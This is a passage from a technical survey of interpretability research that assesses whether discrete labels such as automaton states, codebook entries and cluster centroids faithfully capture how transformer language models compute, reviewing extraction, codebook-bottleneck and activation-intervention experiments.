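### When the tokens determine the state

A finite automaton is an easier case for labels than a hidden Markov model. It has a fixed list of states, and the current state and the next token determine the next state. An observer who knows the rules and has read the text so far therefore always assigns probability 1 to one state and 0 to the rest.

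Researchers can try to extract an automaton from a trained network by studying its answers instead of clustering its activations. The standard algorithm, L*, puts two strings in the same state if no continuation it has tried leads to different answers. Suppose a network accepts only repetitions of "01". Then "01" and "0101" belong in the same state because every continuation leads to the same answer for both. But "0" and "01" belong in different states because adding "1" to "0" gives a valid string, while adding it to "01" gives an invalid one.

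These states are defined by behaviour, whatever the activations look like. The algorithm checks a proposed automaton by looking for strings on which the automaton and the network disagree, but there are infinitely many strings to try. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) guides this search by dividing the activations just before the output into regions. If one region contains strings from two different states of the automaton, either the automaton is wrong or the region needs splitting. The method builds the automaton from the network's answers and uses the regions to look for errors in it.

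They applied it to one-layer transformers trained on seven simple languages, with three training runs for each. For five languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in all three runs. For the other two, it did so in two of the three.

One of those two was parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones. The transformers hadn't learned to handle long parity strings, and were right only 45.8 per cent of the time on the last ten positions of strings of length 100. Yet the method recovered the correct two-state automaton twice, probably because it compared the automaton and the network mostly on short strings. The extracted automata agreed with the transformers at only 49.6 per cent of those late positions. So recovering the right automaton doesn't prove that it describes the network outside the strings used for the check.

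The method was more informative when a network had learned a wrong but regular language. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on valid strings. These models never learned the extra state that marks a string as having already broken the rules. For two languages, the extracted automata also lacked that state, and they correctly predicted all of the transformers' answers, including the mistakes.

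Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, extracted automata indirectly. They trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's answers and its final activation for each string, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. For most languages that the transformer had learned well, the automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string. For four that it had learned badly, agreement was between 69 and 76 per cent. The paper's example automata for poorly learned languages have around 30 states, although fewer than ten would suffice for the true language.

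This method divides the recurrent network's activations into states. Adriaensen and Maene object that these states are aligned with the recurrent network, which only imitates the transformer, and not with the transformer itself. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the state transitions a "simulation", since a transformer of this kind processes the whole string at once and doesn't pass a state from one token to the next. A high agreement score is therefore good evidence about the transformer's answers but weak evidence that its activations contain the same states.

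### States that fail to separate

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, looked for automaton states directly in the activations. They first considered transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, use ordinary soft attention, let each token attend only to earlier ones and have no separate encoding of position. They proved that these transformers can follow an automaton if and only if it never returns to a state after leaving it.

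An automaton that records whether the letter "a" has appeared meets this condition, because its state never changes after the first "a". An automaton that tracks parity doesn't, because every new "1" flips its state.

Li and Cotterell then trained language models on three languages. Two of them, LDP-1 and LDP-2, have automata that meet the condition, and the models learned both perfectly. The third, RDP-1, doesn't meet it, and no model learned it perfectly, though the best still chose a permitted token 98.3 per cent of the time.

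Li and Cotterell joined the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward sublayers at each position and trained a linear classifier to identify the automaton's state from them. For LDP-1 and LDP-2, the activations for different states were linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries could divide them. For RDP-1, the activations were intermixed, and even a nonlinear classifier couldn't identify the state perfectly.

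In the two successful cases, the activations taken together contain a label for the automaton's state. Li and Cotterell trained their classifier on the correct states, so k-means, which isn't given those states, might not find the label. A single layer might not contain it either. Li and Cotterell also didn't swap activations, so the result doesn't show that the offsets are irrelevant.

The clustering method is less likely to explain the failure on RDP-1, because if the activations for two automaton states can't be told apart, no labels computed from them can separate those states, however many clusters are used. Yet the model's outputs were right 98.3 per cent of the time, so a person who looked only at them could easily conclude that the model was following the automaton.

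## Networks trained to pass discrete codes

K-means labels are assigned from outside the network after training. A researcher can instead build labels into a network by forcing parts of it to pass on only vectors from a fixed list. The same vector then replaces any two activations that share a label, so later layers can't use either activation's offset from it. Swapping the two activations at that point can't change anything, so the label is causal by construction.

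In the main attempt of this kind, Tamkin and colleagues added such lists to existing transformers, then trained the networks further. We need to test how much accuracy the networks lose and whether the labels provide any information about the original networks.

### How a codebook works

The list is called a codebook and its vectors are codes. Most of the codebooks held 10,000 codes, each as long as the activation it replaces. For an activation a, the network computes the cosine similarity to every code c:

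sim(a, c) = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

It then replaces a with the unweighted sum of the k most similar codes, so the output depends on which codes matched best but not on how well they matched.

Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). Its cosine similarities to the codes are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. The output is (1, 0) if k is 1, and (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1) if k is 2. An activation of (6, 2) gives the same outputs, because cosine similarity ignores length. With k = 1, a codebook clusters activations by direction, much like K-means on rescaled activations. With a larger k, each activation gets a set of labels instead of one.

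The training combined two losses with equal weight. One was the language-modelling loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The other was the squared distance between the activation that enters a codebook and the sum that leaves it. Without this second loss, the codes could grow ever longer, since their length doesn't affect which ones match, and training could become unstable. The second loss adjusted only the codes, because adjusting the activations as well would have damaged the network's capabilities.

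Training works by calculating how a tiny change in each number would affect the loss. A tiny change in an activation usually doesn't change which codes are chosen, so the earlier layers would have nothing to learn from. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, treats the replacement step as if it had passed the activation on unchanged, but only when calculating these effects. Of the codes, only the chosen ones are updated on each pass.

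### Several codes per token

Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on each attention head and feed-forward block, not on the residual stream, so a token gets several codes per layer even when k is 1. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer adds five codes. After four layers, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the contributions of 20 codes, and the output step uses this sum. A single label for the whole activation would have to identify the entire combination of codes.

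Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) came closer to one label per token in *CodeUnlearn*. They trained T5-small to translate English into French, with a codebook of 25,000 codes on the residual stream in the encoder's third layer, just after attention added its output. Nothing at a token's position could bypass the codebook there. They report a "significant drop in model performance" with one code per token, but give no figure, and they used eight codes per token instead. One label per token at one layer was apparently too restrictive, even though the network could adapt to it during training.

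### A machine with 100 states

Tamkin and colleagues used a 100-state machine as a test case. Each state has a two-digit number and ten possible successors, all equally likely. The network receives one digit at a time, so it has to combine digits into states before it can predict what comes next. The main score is the share of transitions in the network's generated sequences that the machine allows. Random two-digit numbers would score about 10 per cent.

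| Codebooks on | Codes at a time (k) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Heads and feed-forward parts | 1 | 63.7% |
| Heads and feed-forward parts | 4 | 76.3% |
| Heads and feed-forward parts | 16 | 91.5% |
| Heads and feed-forward parts | 128 | 95.8% |

Codebooks on the attention heads alone barely reduced performance, but the feed-forward layers could still pass on any vector. Once those layers also had codebooks, one code at a time was far from enough. Next-token accuracy fell only from 46.4 to 45.3 per cent, but it is a poor measure of the damage because even a perfect model can't predict which of the ten successors will come next.

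Each codebook had 10,000 codes, and about 800 would be enough for perfect prediction, so codebook size doesn't explain the failure. After a state's second digit, the best prediction depends only on that state, which gives 100 cases. After a first digit, it depends on the previous state and the new digit, which gives another 686. More likely, training failed to find a good set of codes for every head and feed-forward part at once, or the steps before the final prediction need finer distinctions than the prediction itself. The requirement was also much stricter than in X's swap test, where four labels came close to being faithful, because that test changed one activation at one layer.

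### Changing the network's state

Many codes in the last three feed-forward parts correspond to states of the machine. One of them is active on the 0 of state 40. When Tamkin and colleagues used such codes to detect states, an average of 97.1 per cent of the detections were correct. For the best single neuron for each state, set to catch the same share of that state's occurrences, an average of 70.5 per cent were correct.

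They then replaced a token's active code with the code for a different state and ran the rest of the network. Over 500 random pairs of states, changing the state codes in the feed-forward layers moved the prediction almost all the way to the new state's. With codes that stand for a state plus the next digit, the prediction became nearly identical to the target. This is good causal evidence, since the network behaved as if the machine were in the other state.

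But the effect depended on changing codes in several layers together. Changing the codes in one feed-forward part, or in all the attention heads, did much less, because the network stores information about the state in several places. A combination of codes across layers therefore determines its behaviour.

The swaps also took place in the 63.7 per cent model, where more than a third of the network's own transitions are invalid. The clearest evidence that labels take part in the computation therefore comes from a network that has learned the machine badly. The 95.8 per cent model would be harder to test this way, because each codebook passes on 128 codes at a time and no single code represents the whole activation.

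### Codebooks on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Tamkin and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In each model, they put codebooks on either the attention heads or the feed-forward parts, but not both.

| Model | Next-token accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% | 2.41 |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% | 2.72 |
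| 410 million, heads, k = 8 | 46.7% | 2.74 |
| 410 million, heads, k = 64 | 48.4% | 2.55 |
| 410 million, feed-forward parts, k = 100 | 42.5% | 3.03 |
| 410 million, feed-forward parts in 16 pieces, k = 64 | 48.5% | 2.57 |

With eight codes per head, the model did about as well as an ordinary one less than half its size. Even this model used 128 codes per token in every layer, eight for each of its 16 heads, and its feed-forward outputs were continuous. Raising the number of codes to 64 per head recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. In the last row, each feed-forward output is cut into 16 pieces, each with its own codebook, which allows many more combinations.

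Accuracy fell less on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, where the model had only one layer. Eight codes per head gave 57.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for the same model after further training without codebooks. With 100 codes on the feed-forward part, accuracy was 59.5 per cent. The simple text and the shallow network may both help. In a shallow network, errors from one bottleneck pass through fewer later ones.

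Some of the codes are easy to describe. In the Wikipedia model, one is active on the names of months after a preposition and another on names that begin with B. In the TinyStories model, a code for fighting can be active on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention. If so, a token's label may be accurate without describing that token. They couldn't interpret many of the codes in the larger model.

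To test whether codes influence the generated text, they looked for codes active on more than half the tokens of a passage, picked out those that seemed to represent a topic, and activated them at every token. The share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5 to 47.5 per cent when the football code replaced one of the eight active codes in each relevant head, and to 95 per cent when it replaced all eight. For video games, the share rose from 2.5 per cent to 55 and 75 per cent respectively. Any text with the word "game" counted as being about video games, but the changes are too large to be explained by this crude scoring.

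### Codes for a frozen network

All these networks adapted to their codebooks, so a comparison that kept the original network fixed is more informative about ordinary transformers. Tamkin and colleagues ran one with codebooks only on the attention heads, using one code per head for the 100-state machine and eight for Wikipedia.

| What the training could change | Valid transitions, 100-state machine | Next-token accuracy, WikiText |
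|---|---|---|
| Codes and network | 96.4% | 46.2% |
| Codes and network, from random weights | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Codes only, to improve predictions | 58.5% | 31.2% |
| Codes only, to reconstruct activations | 43.4% | 28.4% |

The last row is closest to ordinary clustering, because its codes are chosen only to be close to the activations. Replacing the activations with these codes cut valid transitions from 96.8 to 43.4 per cent, and accuracy on Wikipedia from 50.5 to 28.4 per cent. Choosing the codes to improve predictions helped a little, but most of the recovery came when the network's own weights could change as well, so the original network had been using information that the codes left out.

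We can't work out exactly how much information was lost from this result. The codebooks acted on every head in every layer at once, so an error in layer 1 changed the input to all the later layers. The original network also wasn't trained on sums of codes and may have handled them badly for that reason alone. Tamkin and colleagues describe the starting point for the Wikipedia runs in two ways, as a general pretrained model and as one already trained further on WikiText. If they froze the general model, part of the drop comes from unfamiliar text. The network for the 100-state machine doesn't have this problem.

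They also didn't fully tune these runs, and the TinyStories results suggest that this lowered accuracy. On that dataset, codes trained to reconstruct activations gave 51.7 per cent accuracy, while codes trained to improve predictions gave 47.1 per cent. The second run could in principle have arrived at the same codes as the first, so with good tuning it should have done at least as well. Better training might raise the other frozen scores too.

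A frozen model can work with codes if there are enough of them. *Residual vector quantization for KV cache compression in large language model* (2024) describes a way to save memory in Llama-3-8B by compressing its keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens. The first codebook approximates the vector, and each later one approximates the error that remains. The model kept most of its performance with eight codebooks, but its performance fell significantly with six, most severely on a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics.

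In the best version, each codebook has 2,048 codes and each code covers 32 numbers. Eight codes supply 88 bits for those 32 numbers, of which the first code supplies 11. So most of the information the model needed was in the offsets from the first code. The residual stream also stayed continuous.

Codes can describe a frozen model well even if they would make poor replacements. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) fits a codebook to existing models to interpret them. The word "entertainment" got one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews supplied 91 per cent of the tokens with the first code, and positive reviews supplied 97 per cent of those with the second. This is evidence for the descriptive claim, but the causal claim could still be false.

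### Explaining a different network

Tamkin and colleagues concede that "we are interpreting a new network rather than the original one". The further training may have moved information from the offsets into the codes, or taught the network to do without it, so a code for months doesn't prove that the original model had a corresponding state. The frozen runs support this concern, because well-fitted codes should have worked without retraining if the original network had already computed with a few codes per head.

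They write that a transformer's underlying computation "is or can be made sparse". The experiments support "can be made" much better than "is". The experiments also suggest that the new network keeps something from the old one, since starting from trained weights worked far better than starting from random ones (96.4 against 52.4 per cent on the 100-state machine). But some of this advantage may come from more total training, and a network can reuse trained weights without keeping the same intermediate steps.

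One reply is that the original network doesn't need explaining if the discrete one can replace it. A hospital that wants to inspect its model's reasoning could run the codebook version, and the codes would explain the model it uses. Anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that labels capture an ordinary transformer's computation. The reply also works only if the replacement is good enough to use and its codes are readable.

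The 410-million-parameter codebook model was less accurate and slower than the original. It generated 4.6 tokens per second, or 7.2 with a faster method of searching for the best codes, while the original generated 14.8. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) objects to the loss of speed and to the changes in architecture, which make the model harder to use with existing software. It also criticises the evidence for interpretability as mostly qualitative.

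Tamkin and colleagues measured how precisely codes detect simple patterns in text, such as years that begin with 2. The codes' average precision was over 30 per cent higher than that of the best neurons. However, the researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours the codes, because they wrote the patterns after choosing codes that already looked interpretable.

Discrete codes are not necessarily easy to interpret. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that learn to predict a game-like environment called Crafter. The networks' codes were inconsistent, weren't guaranteed to be unique and did little to separate concepts. Language models might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that each code will correspond to a concept.

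Codes can also be hard to change in isolation. Wu and colleagues tried to make their translation model forget chosen topics by deleting the codes associated with them. For "love", they deleted 207 of the 25,000 codes. On sentences containing the word, a standard measure of translation quality fell by more than the model had gained from training. On unrelated sentences, it fell by 38 per cent of that gain, so the deleted codes weren't only about love.

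### Later models with discrete parts

It is hard to say whether the accuracy gap has narrowed since 2023, because later designs that make language models more discrete tend to keep some continuous values that a strict codebook would not allow. The closest successor is the ParityTransformer. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained it from scratch at about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each feed-forward layer can respond only to the features selected by a sparse bottleneck placed before it.

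Large codebooks take up a lot of memory, so Mack and colleagues calculate most of their directions instead of storing them. Each feature has a binary number, and each coordinate of its direction depends on a fixed subset of the digits. The coordinate is positive if the number of ones in that subset is even, and negative if it is odd. For example, feature 5 is 101, so a coordinate that depends on the first and third digits is positive, and one that depends on the first digit alone is negative. With suitable subsets, any two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.04 in the larger. The search for active features is also hierarchical, so the model compares the activation with only some of the features.

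Both sizes of ParityTransformer reached about the same loss as ordinary transformers of the same shape, but only because the ordinary ones were trained on much less text. Each ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens, which is 9.4 times the 2.13 billion used for the small ordinary model and 6.7 times the 3 billion used for the large one. The ParityTransformers were also slower per token. Mack and colleagues put the total training time at 8 to 14 times that of an ordinary model at the larger size. Multiplying their figures gives about 8 for the larger model and 14 for the smaller, so the range seems to cover both sizes.

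A model with the bottleneck can still perform well, but training it takes far more compute. The bottleneck also passes on a strength for each selected feature, which a codebook would discard. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative strengths of the same feature usually correspond to unrelated concepts, so you couldn't tell which concept was present from the list of active features alone. Attention still reads the continuous residual stream. An earlier version with bottlenecks before attention reached a similar loss but was harder to interpret.

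The design gives good control over the model. On three tasks whose mechanisms researchers had already studied, such as choosing the right pronoun, Mack and colleagues could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than they needed with a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model. But in an automated test of how well short descriptions fit the features, the ParityTransformer scored lower (0.796) than two kinds of sparse autoencoder (0.859 and 0.891).

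Learning to predict codes can also improve a language model whose layers compute with continuous activations. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) introduces ConceptLM, which averages the activations of neighbouring tokens and assigns a combination of codes to each average. The model learns to predict the codes for the next group of tokens. Its layers still work on continuous activations, both for single tokens and for groups, so its performance is little evidence of how well a model would work if its layers could pass only codes to each other.

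*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the network's connections discrete, while the values they carry can vary continuously. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one earlier position, and each small feed-forward unit typically reads two numbers and computes a third. Early in training, the network mixes many possible sources for each input, and training gradually narrows the mixture to one source.

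This makes it possible to turn the trained network into a short computer program. For a task that asks whether two successive bits differ, the program simplifies to

y = x + x′ − 2xx′,

where x is the current bit and x′ the previous one. The result is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, though one, on motion in a magnetic field, was right only 2 per cent of the time. All the tasks were small, and Zhang and colleagues warn that some computations would need a network whose depth grows with the length of the input.

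The method also works on tasks such as calculating the height of a falling object. An earlier program-extraction method doesn't apply to these tasks because it relies on a finite set of states, and the height can take any value in a range. The program keeps the height as a number, whereas labels would have to divide it into levels.

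## Interventions on ordinary language models

A network trained to use codes shows what a transformer can learn to do, but not what ordinary language models already do. Experimenters can investigate what ordinary models do by changing their activations while they run, without changing their weights.

Most published experiments of this kind put something new into a model, such as the centroid of another cluster, and check whether the text changes to match. But a label is faithful only if the output stays the same when the activation changes and the label doesn't. It nearly did in X's easiest swaps in small transformers.

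### Inserting another cluster's centroid

The experimenter who sorted layer-20 activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 2,048 clusters also cut a text off at some token, replaced that token's activation after layer 20 with a cluster centroid, and let the model continue the text.

The replacement had the centroid's direction but kept the original activation's distance from the overall mean:

h′ = m + |h − m| c

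Here m is the overall mean, h is the original activation and c is the centroid's direction, scaled to length 1. If m is (0, 0), h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the replacement is (5, 0), because h is 5 away from m. Keeping this distance avoids inserting a vector that is too short, which is a risk with plain averages. The replacement therefore contains one number from the original activation, its distance from the mean, as well as the label.

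In one example, the prompt ended with "import java", the start of a line of Java code that loads a library. Without intervention, the model continued with a library from the "java" family. When the experimenter inserted the centroid of a cluster that consists mostly of the token "org" in such lines, the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", which fits after "org" but not after "java". In the other example, the prompt ended mid-sentence, after "was". When the experimenter inserted the centroid for full stops at the ends of sentences, the model began its continuation with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

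A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce such fitting continuations. But these are the only two examples, and there is no success rate or comparison with random directions. They may also be unusually easy cases, because each cluster consists mainly of one token. If the experimenter inserted the centroid of a cluster of abstract nouns, it isn't obvious which noun the model would continue from.

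The experiment also never inserted the centroid of a token's own cluster. If the label "java in an import line" were enough, inserting that centroid should leave the model's next-token predictions unchanged.

### Moving from one centroid to another

A much larger experiment moves activations between centroids instead of replacing them. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open-weight models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. There were 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so many questions shared an answer. Rana recorded the activation after every layer at the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its answer.

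Each of Rana's centroids is the average activation over all the questions to which the model gave a particular answer, right or wrong. The groups therefore come from the model's output rather than from K-means, and the experiment tests how the activations for each answer are arranged.

Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects, and tested them on the other half. Rana rescaled the activations so that a few large dimensions didn't dominate the distances, then found the nearest centroid to each test question among the centroids for answers of the same kind. In every model, the share of questions nearest to the centroid of the model's own answer jumped at one layer, which Rana calls the onset.

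| Model | Onset | Nearest to own answer, layer before onset | At onset | Wrong answers corrected by a late move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Layer 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% | 83% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids built from a single type of question, such as citizenship, identified the model's answers to other types 91 per cent of the time late in the network. Removing the directions that the model uses to write the answers' names didn't change this result, although Rana can't rule out that the centroids encode a plan to output the name in some other form.

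The last column of the table comes from the intervention. Rana took the questions that a model had answered wrongly, between 121 and 233 per model, and changed the last token's activation at one layer:

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

Here c_given is the centroid of the wrong answer and c_right that of the right one. The model then generated its reply as usual. Rana tried seven depths, from 20 to 90 per cent of the way through each network. The table gives the results at 90 per cent.

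Moves made before the onset corrected at most 1 per cent of the wrong answers. After the onset, later moves corrected more. The moves also grew with depth, from 3–5 per cent of the activation's length at the earliest depth to 42–49 per cent at the latest, but Rana found that size alone didn't explain the difference. At the last depth tested before the onset, moves of 5–8 per cent corrected at most 1 per cent of the answers, while half-sized moves of 6–8 per cent corrected 4–16 per cent at the first depth tested at or after the onset.

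A further check in Llama-3.2-1B used much larger moves at the early layers. At the onset layer, a move of 17 per cent of a typical activation's length corrected 36 per cent of the wrong answers. At earlier layers, a move of the same relative size corrected at most 2 per cent of them, and a move of 44 per cent of the typical length corrected at most 4 per cent, no more than a random move did.

At the latest depth, random moves of the same length as the centroid moves changed the reply in 14–34 per cent of cases, but produced the right answer in only 2–4 per cent. This control is fairly lenient because, in 4,096 dimensions, a random move typically has only about a sixty-fourth of its length along any one direction, so it may barely affect the few directions that determine the answer. Moves towards a third answer are a better comparison because they follow directions between real centroids.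 They produced the third answer in 82–95 per cent of cases, so the effect depends on which centroid the activation moves towards.

### Why a successful move doesn't test the label

Rana's moves leave the offset in place. The original activation is h = c_given + r, where r is its offset from the centroid of the given answer. The moved activation is therefore

h′ = c_right + r.

Suppose, as before, that an activation consists of two numbers, the first either 10 or −10 and the second either 1 or −1. The later layers use the first number to choose between "Paris" and "Rome" and the second to choose between a full stop and a comma after the name. The two centroids are (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Moving the activation (10, 1) by the difference between them gives (−10, 1), so the city changes and the punctuation stays the same. An experimenter who scored only the city would report complete success, even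 though the cluster label doesn't indicate which punctuation mark the model will choose.

Rana scored replies by the answer named in their first line, so other changes in wording or confidence wouldn't show up in the results. The high success rates are good evidence that the differences between centroids influence the model's answers. To test whether the centroid is enough, Rana would have to remove r by replacing h with c_given, then check whether the model's probabilities stayed the same.

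Another of Rana's results suggests that these probabilities depend on more than the label. Some wrong answers were near misses, where the model chose the right answer when given the same question as multiple choice. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the activation for near misses, but between fourth and eighth nearest for other wrong answers. The right answer's rank in the model's output separated the two groups about as well as its centroid's rank did.

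A label that recorded only the model's answer, such as "Chile", would not directly record that Argentina was a close second. It could still be some evidence of this if the centroids for the two countries are always close together and the model often confuses them. Rana didn't separate this possibility from differences between questions with the same answer.

The late moves are large and close to the output, so, as Rana acknowledges, they could write the new answer directly into the activation instead of acting through a representation the model normally uses. Rana considers the sudden onset and the failure of random moves stronger evidence. The questions also have short answers from a fixed list, which makes tight groups more likely than in ordinary text.

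### Grafting and freezing part of an activation

Other experiments change only some of the numbers in an activation. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for "chunks", groups of numbers that return to similar values whenever a word appears. For the word "cheese", they averaged the activations at the word's last token over all its occurrences. They kept only the numbers that stayed close to their average every time, choosing the cut-off so that the chunk detected the word well.

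They tested these chunks in LLaMA-3-8B by grafting, which sets the chosen numbers to their averages at one token of a prompt, and by freezing, which sets them to zero. Grafting the chunk for "cheese", "cake" or "cheesecake" steered the text towards that topic. Freezing a chunk could make the model avoid a word that the prompt was designed to elicit.

Wu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples but give no success rates. The chunks for these words came from a single paragraph about cheese, cake and cheesecake, so they may partly reflect that paragraph. Freezing is also hard to interpret because zero may be an abnormal value. If one of the numbers is close to 3 for every word, it contains no information about cheese, but setting it to zero could still disrupt the model.

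Grafting keeps all the numbers outside the chunk, so it leaves part of the offset in place. It also requires the experimenter to choose a word in advance. To describe every token, Wu and colleagues used a method closer to a cluster label. For each layer of LLaMA-3-8B, they trained 2,000 vectors on the text of Jane Austen's *Emma* and matched each activation to the vector with the most similar direction.

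At layer 10, the average cosine similarity between an activation and its best match was about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees. At that angle, even the best multiple of the matched vector accounts for only a quarter of the activation's squared length. Training lists of different lengths, from 500 to 8,000 vectors, didn't consistently improve the match. The training method was probably part of the problem, because a list of 8,000 vectors could include the best 500 and so match at least as well. No experiment inserted these vectors into the model, so the method that gives every token a label has no causal test.

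Their experiments on small recurrent networks are easier to interpret, because the network's state contains all its memory of earlier letters. One network learned sequences containing the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, and then had to learn the new word ABCDLMN. Whenever D appeared, the experimenters inserted the centroid of the state that comes before L in JKLMN. The altered network predicted the new sequences more accurately than an unaltered one. Changing only the input letter didn't help. The centroid therefore contained enough information to make the network predict L, but this experiment, too, tests steering rather than whether states with the same label are interchangeable.

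*Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, calls it an initial proof of concept and recommends testing it on more models.

### Removing a label's direction

If a model uses the information a label stands for, removing that information should hurt the model's performance. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* tests this for its own codebook method, CLVQ-VAE, and for an older clustering method, LACOAT. The tests cover four models and three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, detecting toxic comments, and sorting news by topic.

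LACOAT takes up to 20 occurrences of each word that appears at least five times. It starts with each occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance from the centroids, until 400 clusters remain. CLVQ-VAE instead trains 400 codes to help predict a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. The predictor also receives the lower layer's continuous activations, so a good prediction wouldn't show that the codes alone are enough.

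For each text, the researchers found the token that contributed most to the model's answer and looked up its code or centroid, z. They then removed that direction from x, a vector that represents the whole text:

x′ = x − (x · z / |z|²) z

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). In BERT and RoBERTa, x is the activation of a special token at the start of the text, and in the other two models it is the average over all tokens. Finally, a separate classifier, trained on the unaltered vectors, tried to identify the right category from x′. These are some of its accuracies, in per cent:

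| Model and task | Nothing removed | Random direction | LACOAT centroid | CLVQ-VAE code | Another code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8 | 81.9 | 62.7 | 5.9 | 62.0 |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 53.1 | 77.6 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91.2 | 91.2 | 56.3 | 61.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, film reviews | 87.3 | 87.5 | 67.4 | 61.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, news topics | 88.8 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 71.4 |

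The last column gives the average accuracy after removing a code that other tokens used but the chosen token didn't. In eight of the nine cases with this control, removing the chosen token's own code lowered accuracy more. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on news topics.

Removing the CLVQ-VAE code caused the largest drop in five of the 12 combinations of model and task, and removing the LACOAT centroid did so in three. Other methods caused the largest drop in the remaining four. CLVQ-VAE caused a larger drop than LACOAT in eight of the 12, though in one of those the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points.

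The most extreme result was RoBERTa's 5.9 per cent accuracy on film reviews. The classifier must still have received plenty of information about sentiment, because with only two categories it would otherwise have been right about half the time. Removing the direction apparently moved most reviews to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, so it labelled positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive.

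The test also removes a direction rather than a label, so it deletes any part of the offset that lies along z and leaves the rest. A separate classifier produces the result, so the language model's later layers never process the altered vector. The experiment therefore shows that these directions matter to a classifier of the model's activations, but not that the model uses them.

CLVQ-VAE's codes did help people predict the model's answers. In a study of only 19 sentences from film reviews, fourteen annotators guessed whether the model had judged a sentence positive or negative. They saw word clouds made from the tokens that shared a code or cluster, but not the sentence itself. Their guesses matched the model's answer 78 per cent of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54 per cent with LACOAT.

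### What surrounds the altered activation

In most of these experiments, the experimenter changes one activation and leaves thousands of others alone. In the Java example, the token "java" kept its original activations at all the layers before the change, and tokens the model wrote afterwards could still attend to those activations in the early layers. The rest of the prompt was also unaltered.

Leaving the other tokens' activations unedited makes successful steering more impressive, because those activations still favour the original continuation. But it can hide a failure when testing whether the label is enough. Suppose an experimenter replaces the activation of one French word with its centroid, and the centroid doesn't record that the text is in French. The next layer's attention can recover the language from the neighbouring words, so the model's predictions may hardly change. The label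 would look sufficient only because the other tokens still had their full activations.

Rana's early moves may illustrate the same problem. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last token only at the onset layer, through attention to earlier tokens, and overwrites anything an experimenter added in earlier layers. Rana hasn't tested this explanation. If it is right, we can't learn how the model represents its answer from the last token's activation before the onset, because most of the relevant information is still at earlier tokens.

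The model may also never produce the inserted vector on its own. Keeping the original distance from the mean, as in the Qwen experiment, removes only one source of this problem. An average over many contexts can still combine values that never occur together. Even Rana's moved activations, which keep their offsets, may be unnatural, because an offset that is common among questions answered "Chile" may be rare among questions answered "Argentina". Damage after an intervention therefore doesn't prove that the model needed the information in the offset.

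Successful steering also does not show that the model normally computes with labels. The model may respond strongly to large moves between centroids and also use small differences around each centroid, as the gentle logistic function did.

### Replacing every activation

A stricter test would remove all the offsets at once. The experimenter would fit K clusters to the activations at one layer, then run the model on new text and replace every token's activation at that layer with its centroid. Later layers could not use attention to recover the lost details from other tokens, because those tokens' activations would also have been replaced. The experimenter would measure the added loss, meaning the increase in the model's average prediction error, for a range of K.

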